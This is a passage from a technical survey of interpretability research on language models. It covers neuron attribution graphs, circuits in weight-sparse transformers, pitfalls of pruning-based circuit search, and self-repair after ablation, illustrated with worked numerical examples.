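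*ADAG* also shows that correlation and influence can differ sharply. The researchers took more than 150 variants of a prompt that sometimes led Llama to give harmful medical advice, and correlated each group's contribution with how often the variant produced such advice. They then changed the groups' activations on the original prompt, which normally produced harmful advice 28% of the time. Of the five groups reported in detail, two responded as the correlation predicted. For the other three, setting the group to zero moved the rate in the direction opposite to the prediction. For instance, one group contributed more on variants that produced harmful advice less often, so removing it should have raised the rate, but the rate fell to zero. The mismatch may come partly from testing only one prompt. Still, the GPT-2 XL correlations could not have revealed such a reversal.

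### What the scores and descriptions miss

Choosing neurons by their descriptions is risky because a description can miss what a neuron does in a particular task. In Arora and colleagues' own addition example, neuron 10436 in layer 28 contributes strongly when a sum ends in 7 and hardly at all otherwise, but its description is about years in texts on US presidents. Some of the 234 neurons left out of the Dallas diagram may be just as important as the 23 in it.

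Descriptions are also based mainly on the texts that activate a neuron most. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but noticeably harder across their full range of activations. So a label that fits a neuron's highest activations may not fit a moderate activation on the Dallas prompt.

Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. Leaving them out makes the diagrams easier to read, since these neurons aren't specific to capitals. But they still contribute to the sums of downstream neurons, so the diagrams don't show everything that drives those neurons.

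The sum of the top five logits is also an imperfect target. A neuron that adds the same amount to all five gets a high score, even though it doesn't change which of the five tokens is most likely.

The linearisation has a more serious blind spot, which is successful inhibition. Suppose the first of a gated neuron's two sums would be 2 without a certain upstream neuron, which contributes −6 and brings it down to −4. If the second sum is 1, the downstream activation falls from 1.76 to −0.07, a change of −1.83. But at −4, SiLU's multiplier is only 0.018, and RelP freezes it there. With the halving rule, the edge comes out as

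−6 × 0.018 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.05

or about a thirtieth of the real effect. The better the upstream neuron keeps the downstream one quiet, the weaker the connection looks. Freezing attention also hides any influence on where a head attends, as it does in transcoder graphs.

These scores have an advantage over transcoder graphs because they need no error terms for what a trained substitute failed to reproduce. It is less clear how much this helps. Shabalin and Piotrowski also used RelP to build graphs from Gemma's neurons, but they kept only the most active neurons on each token, so their graphs needed error terms again. They measured how much of the influence in each graph passes through its units rather than its error terms. By this measure, Google's transcoders did better than neurons at practical sizes, but another type of transcoder did not.

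### From one prompt to another

A connection traced on the Dallas prompt would be more interesting if it also appeared in other questions of the same kind. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined this for six tasks and five models, including Llama 3.2 3B. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of units as that example's circuit, then asked how much of it consisted of units that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They also compared the damage from removing a task's own recurring units with the damage from removing those of other tasks:

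| Units | Method | Typical share that recurs | Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of large components are consistent but not specific to a task, because every task depends on most of the same MLP layers. Neuron circuits are specific to a task, but most of each circuit changes from one example to the next. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons, so replacing neurons with features doesn't obviously solve this problem.

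The 4% figure is less of a problem for the circuits in Llama 3.1 than it sounds. The top 10% of neurons in these models is between 23,000 and 35,000 neurons, so 4% of them is around a thousand, several times more than the 200 or so that were enough for agreement. Most of the rest probably had little effect and entered the list largely by chance. Removing the recurring neurons did far more damage on most tasks than removing random ones, so a small, stable core seems compatible with a long, unstable tail. L23/N8079 could well belong to such a core, while a low-ranked edge on one prompt is more likely to belong to the tail.

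The results also depend on the method. For the same task, integrated gradients and RelP produced neuron circuits that shared only 16% of their combined neurons. An edge found by both methods is safer to trust than one found by only one of them.

Changing the prompt's wording can also change the circuit. *ADAG* found that beyond the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens often aren't enough to explain a neuron's activation, so a change much earlier in the prompt can alter what drives it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) traced circuits for the same task with different sentence templates and found that they fell into two groups, with large overlaps within each group and almost none between them.

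Little overlap between circuits doesn't prove that the model works differently, however. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task, using words of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but so did circuits from repeated runs with words of the same frequency. When the researchers tested each circuit on the other groups of words, the differences didn't matter. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. When a model has several interchangeable routes, a search may keep different ones on different runs.

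A better test is whether a circuit from one version of a task still works on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compared 136 pairs of task versions that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other version. In 86, only one of the two did, and in 7, neither did. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the counts were 26, 37 and 3, in the same order. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 on recalling the eighth item. These circuits consist of attention heads and MLP layers, so neuron circuits might transfer better or worse.

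Rai and colleagues also show that averaging over examples can hide such differences. They mixed addition problems with a task about which object is in which box, and extracted a single circuit from Llama. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as good as circuits extracted from each task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, and almost all of the mixed circuit's edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. A high score on 40 held-out sentences could therefore reflect several mechanisms that averaging has merged.

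The missing experiment is fairly simple for a single connection. Researchers could take an edge into L23/N8079, set the upstream neuron to zero on each of the 50 questions and on reworded versions of them, and record how much L23/N8079's activation changes. Comparing these changes with the edge scores would show how accurate the linearised estimates are for individual neurons, and whether the upstream neuron matters for capitals in general or only for the Dallas question.

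## A sparse model that closes quotation marks, read weight by weight

In the Llama circuits for subject-verb agreement, each neuron still had about 100 incoming edges on average, too many for anyone to read one at a time. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained language models with few connections from the start. One of these models, built at OpenAI, closes quotation marks with a circuit of nine connections, all of which a reader can follow from the opening mark to the prediction. This circuit holds up well, but the search method that found it is less reliable because it can also find small, tidy circuits for things a model doesn't do.

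### Training with few weights

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, trained on Python code. After each training step, Gao and colleagues keep only the largest weights in each matrix by absolute value and set the rest to zero. They start with all the weights in use and gradually reduce the share they keep, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again only if a single update makes it larger in absolute value than the smallest weight still in use.

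A neuron in such a model reads from only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels, and writes to only a few. Two neurons therefore have a virtual weight only if the earlier one writes to a channel that the later one reads. If the earlier neuron writes to 4 of 2,048 channels and the later one reads from 4, with both sets chosen at random, the chance that they share a channel is less than 1%. In GPT-2 XL, nearly every pair has a virtual weight, and many of these are interference weights.

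Most of the models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each stage. *Sparse Transformer* relies on sparse activations alone, with eight active neurons per layer on each token. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction.

Among models of the same total size, those with fewer nonzero weights make worse predictions but have smaller circuits. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improves its predictions and makes its circuits smaller.

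### Searching for the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two continuations of Python code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. Each node in a circuit is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

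Every node has a switch, and training adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + penalty × number of nodes kept

Switching a node off replaces its activation with its average over the training text, which is called mean ablation. Each switch has the same setting for every prompt and token, so the resulting circuit is for the whole task rather than a single prompt.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with equal training loss and found that the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges. This count favours the sparse model somewhat, because a sparse model has fewer edges everywhere. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of an image classifier's weights after training. The circuits then had about a third or a ninth as many weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes.

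Training for sparsity seems to achieve more than removing weights afterwards. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on small models trained on simple stories, counting nodes instead of edges. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks, but only two of them did on a third task, where the difference was also smaller.

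### Nine connections from one quotation mark to the next

A Python string has to close with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. To complete code such as print("hello"), the model has to carry the type of mark from the opening token to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues found a circuit that does this almost perfectly with 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The first MLP layer computes two signals from each token's embedding. A "quote detector", number 985, is positive on both kinds of opening mark. A "quote type classifier", number 460, is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. In layer 10, attention head 82 uses the detector as its key, which determines how much attention a token receives, and the classifier as its value, which is what the head copies. The last token's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the earlier token with a strong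 detector signal and copies its quote type.

The paper's text calls the two signals neurons, while its diagram labels them as residual channels. The diagram is probably right, because a GELU neuron's output can't be strongly negative, whereas a channel can. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, identify the circuit's two neurons as number 863, which is active on double marks, and number 2790, which is active on single ones. If both write to both channels, then

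detector = double neuron + single neuron

classifier = double neuron − single neuron

with all weights set to 1 or −1 for simplicity. The nine edges would then be two into the neurons, four from the neurons to the two channels, two from those channels into the attention head, and one out of it.

Suppose the active neuron has an activation of 2 and the later token's query is 3. The opening mark's attention score is 3 × 2 = 6. If 20 other tokens have a score of 0, the softmax gives the opening mark 95% of the attention, and the head outputs 0.95 times the classifier:

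| Opening mark | Double neuron | Single neuron | Detector | Classifier | Head output at the later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Single | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −1.9 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A positive output raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative output raises the score of the single one. So a neuron's activation on one token sets the prediction many tokens later, through weights that are all known. The circuit also explains why the head attends to the opening mark, while attribution graphs with frozen attention leave that explanation out.

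### How well the circuit holds up

Gao and colleagues tested whether the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all the training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting the query to zero raised it by 0.000147. A constant therefore accounts for roughly 80% of what the query contributes. Both increases are small because few tokens depend on this head.

They also looked at the channel that receives the head's output, on ordinary code as well as on the task's prompts. Its activation is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They picked this example because it is so clean; other nodes are less consistent.

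OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that the circuit still works when the rest of the model is removed, and that the model fails at the task without the circuit's few edges.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in total, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may serve other purposes, or none. A person can check all 41 by hand, and the list is complete, unlike the lists of ten upstream neurons in the GPT-2 XL studies. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

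The researchers are less optimistic about larger circuits, such as one that tracks whether a Python variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token where the code defines the variable, and a later head uses that name to find the definition and copy the type. The components involved have 100 edges, and they describe their account as partial.

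### Predicting a failure from the bracket circuit

A circuit for closing lists allows a harder test, because it implies that the model makes mistakes nobody had looked for. The model must end a simple list with one closing bracket and a nested list (a list inside another list) with two.

The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and a head in layer 2 sums them into one bracket signal. This head's query is close to zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to every token and outputs the average of the bracket signal over the text so far. This average measures the density of opening brackets, although Gao and colleagues call it the nesting depth. One bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1, and one in 40 gives 0.025.

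A head in layer 4 turns the average into a yes-or-no signal. It has an attention sink, a fixed score that draws attention away from the tokens. If the average is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. If the average is high, the tokens get most of the attention and the head raises the score of the double closing bracket.

Suppose the tokens' score is 50 times the average and the sink's score is 7.5. Treating the tokens as one competitor, the softmax gives:

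| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Attention on tokens | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 8% | One bracket, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 92% | Two brackets, correct |
| Long simple list | 1 | 40 | 0.025 | 0.2% | One bracket, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.7% | One bracket, wrong |
| Simple list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.2 | 92% | Two brackets, wrong |

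Gao and colleagues found both kinds of mistake. The model closed a simple list with two brackets when a code comment contained unmatched opening brackets, and it closed nested lists with only one bracket when they were long enough. The second mistake also occurred in the full, unpruned model, and it tracked the strength of the channel that holds the average.

This is better evidence than a low loss on the task, because pruning didn't use such inputs. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. They may use the same averaging method, but a model could get worse on long lists for other reasons, so the failure alone doesn't identify the circuit. In the sparse model, the link with the channel's strength makes the explanation much more specific.

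The published circuit simplifies what the model does. A head in layer 3 writes to the same channel as the layer 2 head and appears to amplify its signal. Gao and colleagues removed the layer 3 head and scaled up the layer 2 head's output to compensate. To justify this, they replaced the layer 3 output with a multiple of the layer 2 output across all the training text. The loss rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the layer 3 output to zero. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition if used freely. The components in the simplified circuit have 283 edges, and the omitted parts have another 1,217.

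### Circuits for a task the model can't do

Drori's replication also tested whether pruned circuits match the models they come from. The models have two layers, and one of their tasks is to continue sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she", depending on the name.

In a nonsense version of the task, the correct word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would learn this rule from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the "correct" word more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, but a 30-node circuit is still small enough to be mistaken for a real finding.

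Even circuits for real tasks could work differently from the original model. In one pronoun task, an attention head in the original model attended strongly to the name. Pruning removed the nodes that direct the head's attention, so in the circuit it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the nodes it kept for copying information were active almost only on names.

Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One node was positive on male names and near zero on female ones in the original model, but near zero on male names and negative on female ones in the pruned circuit. This change may be smaller than it looks, because if pruning removed an input that added 1 on every name, values of 1 and 0 would become 0 and −1, which separate the two groups equally well. Another node's change is harder to explain this way. In the pruned circuit, but not in the original model,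 its activation on the last token depended on the gender of the first name in the sentence.

The most practical problem was that pruned circuits could fail on new inputs. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name's gender. Drori pruned only on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The original model was right on 89% of these sentences and on 81% of sentences whose names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the shortcut and were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

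Drori notes that these results concern the pruning method, not sparse training itself. Drori also switched nodes off by zeroing them, because this gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. Mean ablation would also have needed about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The quotation-mark circuit has support that Drori's circuits lacked, especially the check of its output channel on ordinary code. The criticism applies more to the sixteenfold difference in size, because that result depends on many circuits that nobody checked by hand.

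### How removing nodes can create behaviour

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition explained the nonsense result in a comment on Drori's post. In a large network, many nodes have effects that cancel out. A search that can remove any of these nodes can leave selected effects uncancelled.

Suppose three nodes respond to male names and add 4, −3 and −1 to the score of "is". In the full model these sum to zero, so male names have no effect on "is". If the search keeps only the first node, male names raise the score by 4, and the pruned model appears to implement the nonsense rule. Mean ablation doesn't prevent this. If half the names are male, it fixes the contributions of the two removed nodes at their averages, −1.5 and −0.5, so the total is 2 for male names and −2 for female ones.

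A stricter test would put removed nodes back in different combinations. If the removed nodes really don't matter, the circuit should work whichever of them are present:

| Removed nodes put back | Effect of a male name on "is" |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| The one that adds −3 | 1 |
| The one that adds −1 | 3 |
| Both | 0 |

Random ablation tests some of these combinations, while adversarial ablation searches for the most damaging one, which here is putting both back. Adversarial ablation is more demanding because a random sample could easily miss the worst combination when there are thousands of nodes. It can also be unfair, because an adversary that can choose a different combination for each input may exploit noise to break a correct circuit. The commenter's group therefore makes the adversary use one combination for a whole batch of text.

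*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* builds this test into training. Its method requires a four-layer language model's output to be preserved when an adversary fully or partly removes any combination of the weight components that an input supposedly doesn't need. Gao and colleagues considered a different test, which replaces each irrelevant node's activation with its value on some other text. In early trials, this test was much harder to pass than mean ablation.

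### A smaller divisor after pruning

Normalization gives pruned circuits another advantage. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the correct token, and the final LayerNorm divides by 5. The token's score rises by 10 / 5 = 2. If pruning keeps only two of these nodes and removes most of the other activity in the stream, the divisor might fall to 1. The score then rises by 2 / 1 = 2, so the two nodes seem to contribute as much as all ten did. With the divisor frozen at 5, they would raise the score by only 2 / 5 = 0.4.

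Drori tested this by freezing the pruned model's divisors at their values from the original model, and the circuits became much larger. The effect on new inputs was mixed. On same-gender sentences, circuits with frozen divisors did better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one. Drori suspects that luck in choosing the training settings may explain part of this.

Zhang used a gentler rule for the image classifiers, letting the divisor grow but never fall below its original value. Without this rule, circuits matched their model less accurately, and the drop was far larger for the dense model than for the model with 90% of its weights removed. The sparser model's circuits therefore looked smaller than they should have. Gao and colleagues' comparison could well have the same bias, though it could be larger or smaller because Zhang removed weights after training.

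### When a single weight matters

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked when each weight matters instead of searching for circuits. They set one MLP weight to zero, ran the model on a large body of text, and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then used the most affected passages to write a short Python function describing where the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". It wrote 100 candidate functions for each weight, and the researchers kept the best.

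To score a function, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the function applies:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss with the weight removed everywhere − normal loss)

The inverse score uses the same formula, but with the weight restored only where the function doesn't apply. A good function has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose the normal loss is 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410. If restoring the weight only where the function applies gives 2.3401, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the function doesn't apply gives 2.3409, the inverse is 0.1.

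The final score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Here it is 0.9, and a weight counts as interpretable if it scores at least 0.75. The function may apply to at most half of the text, so a function that covers a random half would score only about 0.5.

The strictest test scored each function on ten new samples of text and counted the weight only if its average was reliably high:

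| Model | Interpretable on the original text | On one new sample | On ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These rates cover only nonzero weights. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because both were trained on the same stories. Gao and colleagues' model was trained on Python, which may be easier to describe with simple rules about tokens. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

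The gap exists partly because a single weight in a dense model rarely has much effect. The test works best for weights with large effects, and about a quarter of those in the sparse models passed it. Later layers may also compensate for a removed weight, which would hide its importance in any of the models.

The individual results add detail that a neuron's activation can't provide. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model is active on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, some of which matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit ones. A neuron in Drori's sparse model is active on verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Some of its inputs raise its activation on those verbs, while others lower it on verbs of thought, such as "believed". The neuron's activation alone wouldn't show whether "believed" had no effect or a negative one.

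The functions can also be too simple. One weight in the string-closing circuit keeps the model from predicting a closing mark while a string is still open. A function based only on the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the function could also use up to eight earlier tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Some of the 85% of weights that failed in this model may also need more complex functions. Even a perfect function would describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

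### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this inefficiency comes from the hardware. The fast matrix units on an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 16 times as much arithmetic as the rest of the chip, but they work on dense blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this kind can never match dense ones in efficiency. They hope instead to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for mechanisms that also occur in larger models.

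Even that is a long way off. Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both this limit and the cost as unsolved.

### From sparse models to dense ones

The alternative is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with "bridges" before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also requires that either model can take over from the other partway through and still give nearly the dense model's predictions.

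The researchers tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. On a prompt with a double-quoted string, they changed one channel in the sparse model to the value it would have for a single-quoted string, then translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In another test, they changed a channel that helps determine whether a line of code ends in a colon, and the dense model's output shifted in the expected direction, but less strongly.

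This shows that the sparse model's channel corresponds to something the dense model uses, but the dense model may use different connections to compute that signal or pass it on.

Other comparisons suggest that sparse and dense circuits often differ. In the sparse-attention GPT-2 from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, the important attention heads and connections overlap only partly with those of the original model, though more than chance would predict. The researchers expected this because they aim to reorganise the computation. A circuit found in the sparse model is therefore only a hypothesis about the original model.

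How much two circuits seem to overlap also depends on how they are compared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to predict steps in formal proofs. Many attention heads had tied importance scores. When a fixed rule broke the ties the same way in both models, the two versions seemed to share many of their ten most important heads. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell sharply. The overlap between groups of connections was low throughout, and sometimes close to what random selection would give.

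Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work on the dense model's own weights. They approximate each weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones, with a set of new units in between:

W ≈ A × B

Each unit reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B. A unit with 3 inputs and 4 outputs has 7 weights but contributes to 12 entries of the original matrix. The method chooses A and B to reproduce the matrix's output on a small sample of text.

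Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way gave a loss of 3.90, and fine-tuning the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as many tokens. The method also worked on single matrices in Qwen3.5-27B, which is far larger than any of the sparse models above. The method's circuits needed fewer edges than those from transcoders.

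The savings come with less sparsity, since the GPT-2 version keeps about 32% of the weights, compared with 0.1% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. A reader would therefore have many more connections to trace per neuron. Yan and colleagues rank units by attribution instead of searching for the set that gives the lowest loss, which makes the selective cancellation behind the nonsense circuit less likely. But they still replace all the other units with their averages at once, so restoring those units in random or adversarial combinations would be a useful test here too.

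## How later layers make up for a removed component

Many of the experiments so far removed a unit and recorded how much the model's output changed. That change can greatly understate what the unit contributes, because removing it also changes the input to later layers, whose new outputs often make up for part of what was lost. Researchers call this self-repair. Work from 2026 suggests that much of it comes from later units that oppose the removed unit's signal even in the intact model, and that it may be weaker in larger models.

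Suppose a component adds 2.0 to the correct answer's score. When an experimenter removes it, later layers contribute 1.4 more than before, so the score falls by only 0.6. The component's direct effect is 2.0, but its total effect is 0.6. At least two mechanisms could produce these numbers:

| Mechanism | State | Component | Later layers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | Intact | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
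| Backup | Component removed | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Opposition | Intact | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Opposition | Component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A backup may take over part of the removed component's work, or opposing layers, which were subtracting 1.4 from the score in the intact model, may stop doing so when the component's signal disappears. The score falls by 0.6 in both cases, so measuring only the fall can't distinguish them.

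### Where the repair comes from

Much of the research uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The usual score is the margin, the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". A few attention heads produce most of this margin by copying "Mary" to the end of the sentence and raising its logit.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, set the outputs of such heads to zero and accounted for the whole difference between what they removed and what the margin lost. With the ten most important heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits:

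| Source of the repair | Logits restored |
|---|---|
| Heads that suppress copied names subtract less | 0.32 |
| All other heads and MLP layers, net | 0.51 |
| Final normalization | 0.14 |

The first row shows opposition to the answer weakening after the removal. The second row is a net total over hundreds of components. It looks like backup, but some of those components may also have been opposing the answer before the removal.

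In GPT-2 Small, backup heads can offset most of the damage from removing other heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main copying heads, and the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight known backup heads had raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

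Backup heads are hard to find in an intact model because removing one changes little. Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head's effect before and after removing the three main heads, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. This ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best attribution method applied to the intact model scored 0.67.

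Larger models seem to repair less. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing enough copying heads to take away 0.5 logits from each. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12. One reason is that suppressing heads normally subtract 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model has less suppression to lose. Its other heads also made up for much less of the remaining damage. Repair declined similarly with size in OPT, another family of models. These results all come from one task, so ablations in large models could still mislead on other tasks.

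### The Hydra effect

Researchers had already seen backup heads in GPT-2 Small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Their 1,209 prompts asked for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played (baseball).

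One experiment ablated a layer by replacing its output at the last token with its output on 15 other prompts, then compared the total change in the logit of the model's top answer with the layer's direct effect on that logit. Ablation should do at least as much damage as the loss of the direct effect, since it also deprives later layers of information, but for most layers and prompts it did less.

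In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Many late MLP layers normally lowered the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. When the researchers ablated attention layers in the middle of the model, this backup and reduced opposition together restored about 70% of the lost logit, the same share as in the worked example. The balance between the two effects shifted with depth. After ablation of attention layer 23 of 32, almost all of the repair came from MLP layers lowering the answer's logit less.

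This model repairs itself even though DeepMind trained it without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout. Dropout had been one suspected cause of backup heads because it switches off random units during training, which favors models with redundant components.

### A head that suppresses copied words

The clearest case of a head opposing earlier layers is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied in *Copy Suppression*. On the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

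The head's weights fit this description across most of the vocabulary. For 85% of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. For 96%, when the model predicts the token, the head attends to it more than to any other token. On ordinary web text, copy suppression accounts for about 77% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

The head lowers a repeated word's logit more when earlier layers predict that word more confidently. If an experimenter removes the upstream copying heads, the head has little left to suppress, so it subtracts less from the word's logit. In the task with Mary and John, this head and a similar one in layer 11 accounted for 39% of the self-repair after researchers removed the three main copying heads.

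Backup heads raise the logit of a name they attend to, but the main copying heads normally reduce their attention to it. Removing the copying heads therefore makes the backup heads attend to the name more. It is less clear which part of the copying heads' output reduces this attention. When McDougall and colleagues removed only the part that directly raises the name's logit, most backup heads hardly changed, so they must depend mainly on something else in that output.

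### Normalization and single neurons

Some repair happens without any later head or neuron changing its output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. As in pruned circuits, this usually shrank the residual stream and therefore the final LayerNorm's divisor, which raised the logits that remained.

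If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no later component changes its output, the correct token's logit changes by

change = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, rather than −0.5, so the 2% difference in the divisor makes up for more than half of the head's contribution.

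On the tokens where each head mattered most, rescaling made up for about 30% of the head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. They had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. They also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Rushing and Nanda also looked at neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most on a given token made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In the model they examined most closely, such neurons usually lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. But choosing the strongest of 11,008 neurons on every token is bound to produce some large numbers. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the layer's neurons also shift slightly, in directions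 that largely cancel out.

The neurons responsible for self-repair changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The amount of repair also varied. For the same head, later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

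### A constant response that looks like a rescue

Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. The one or two neurons that they altered in each of their four models carry about half of the model's preference for "true" or "false" as the verdict on a statement. From the responses of the 81 downstream units to this signal at several strengths, they propose a straight-line rule:

contribution = constant + slope × signal

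The signal is 1 in the intact model, 0 when it no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it takes the value it would have for the opposite statement. Of the 81 units, 68 had a clear slope, which was negative for 52 of them. Lines fitted to three settings predicted two others with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. A backup that switched on only after damage would have given a flat line with a bend in it.

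A unit with a negative slope can look like a backup even though it always responds to the signal by the same rule. With a constant of 0.5 and a slope of −1.5, the unit contributes −1.0 when the signal is 1 (the intact model), 0.5 when the signal is 0, and 2.0 when the signal is reversed to −1. It therefore opposes the answer in the intact model and supports it in the other two cases.

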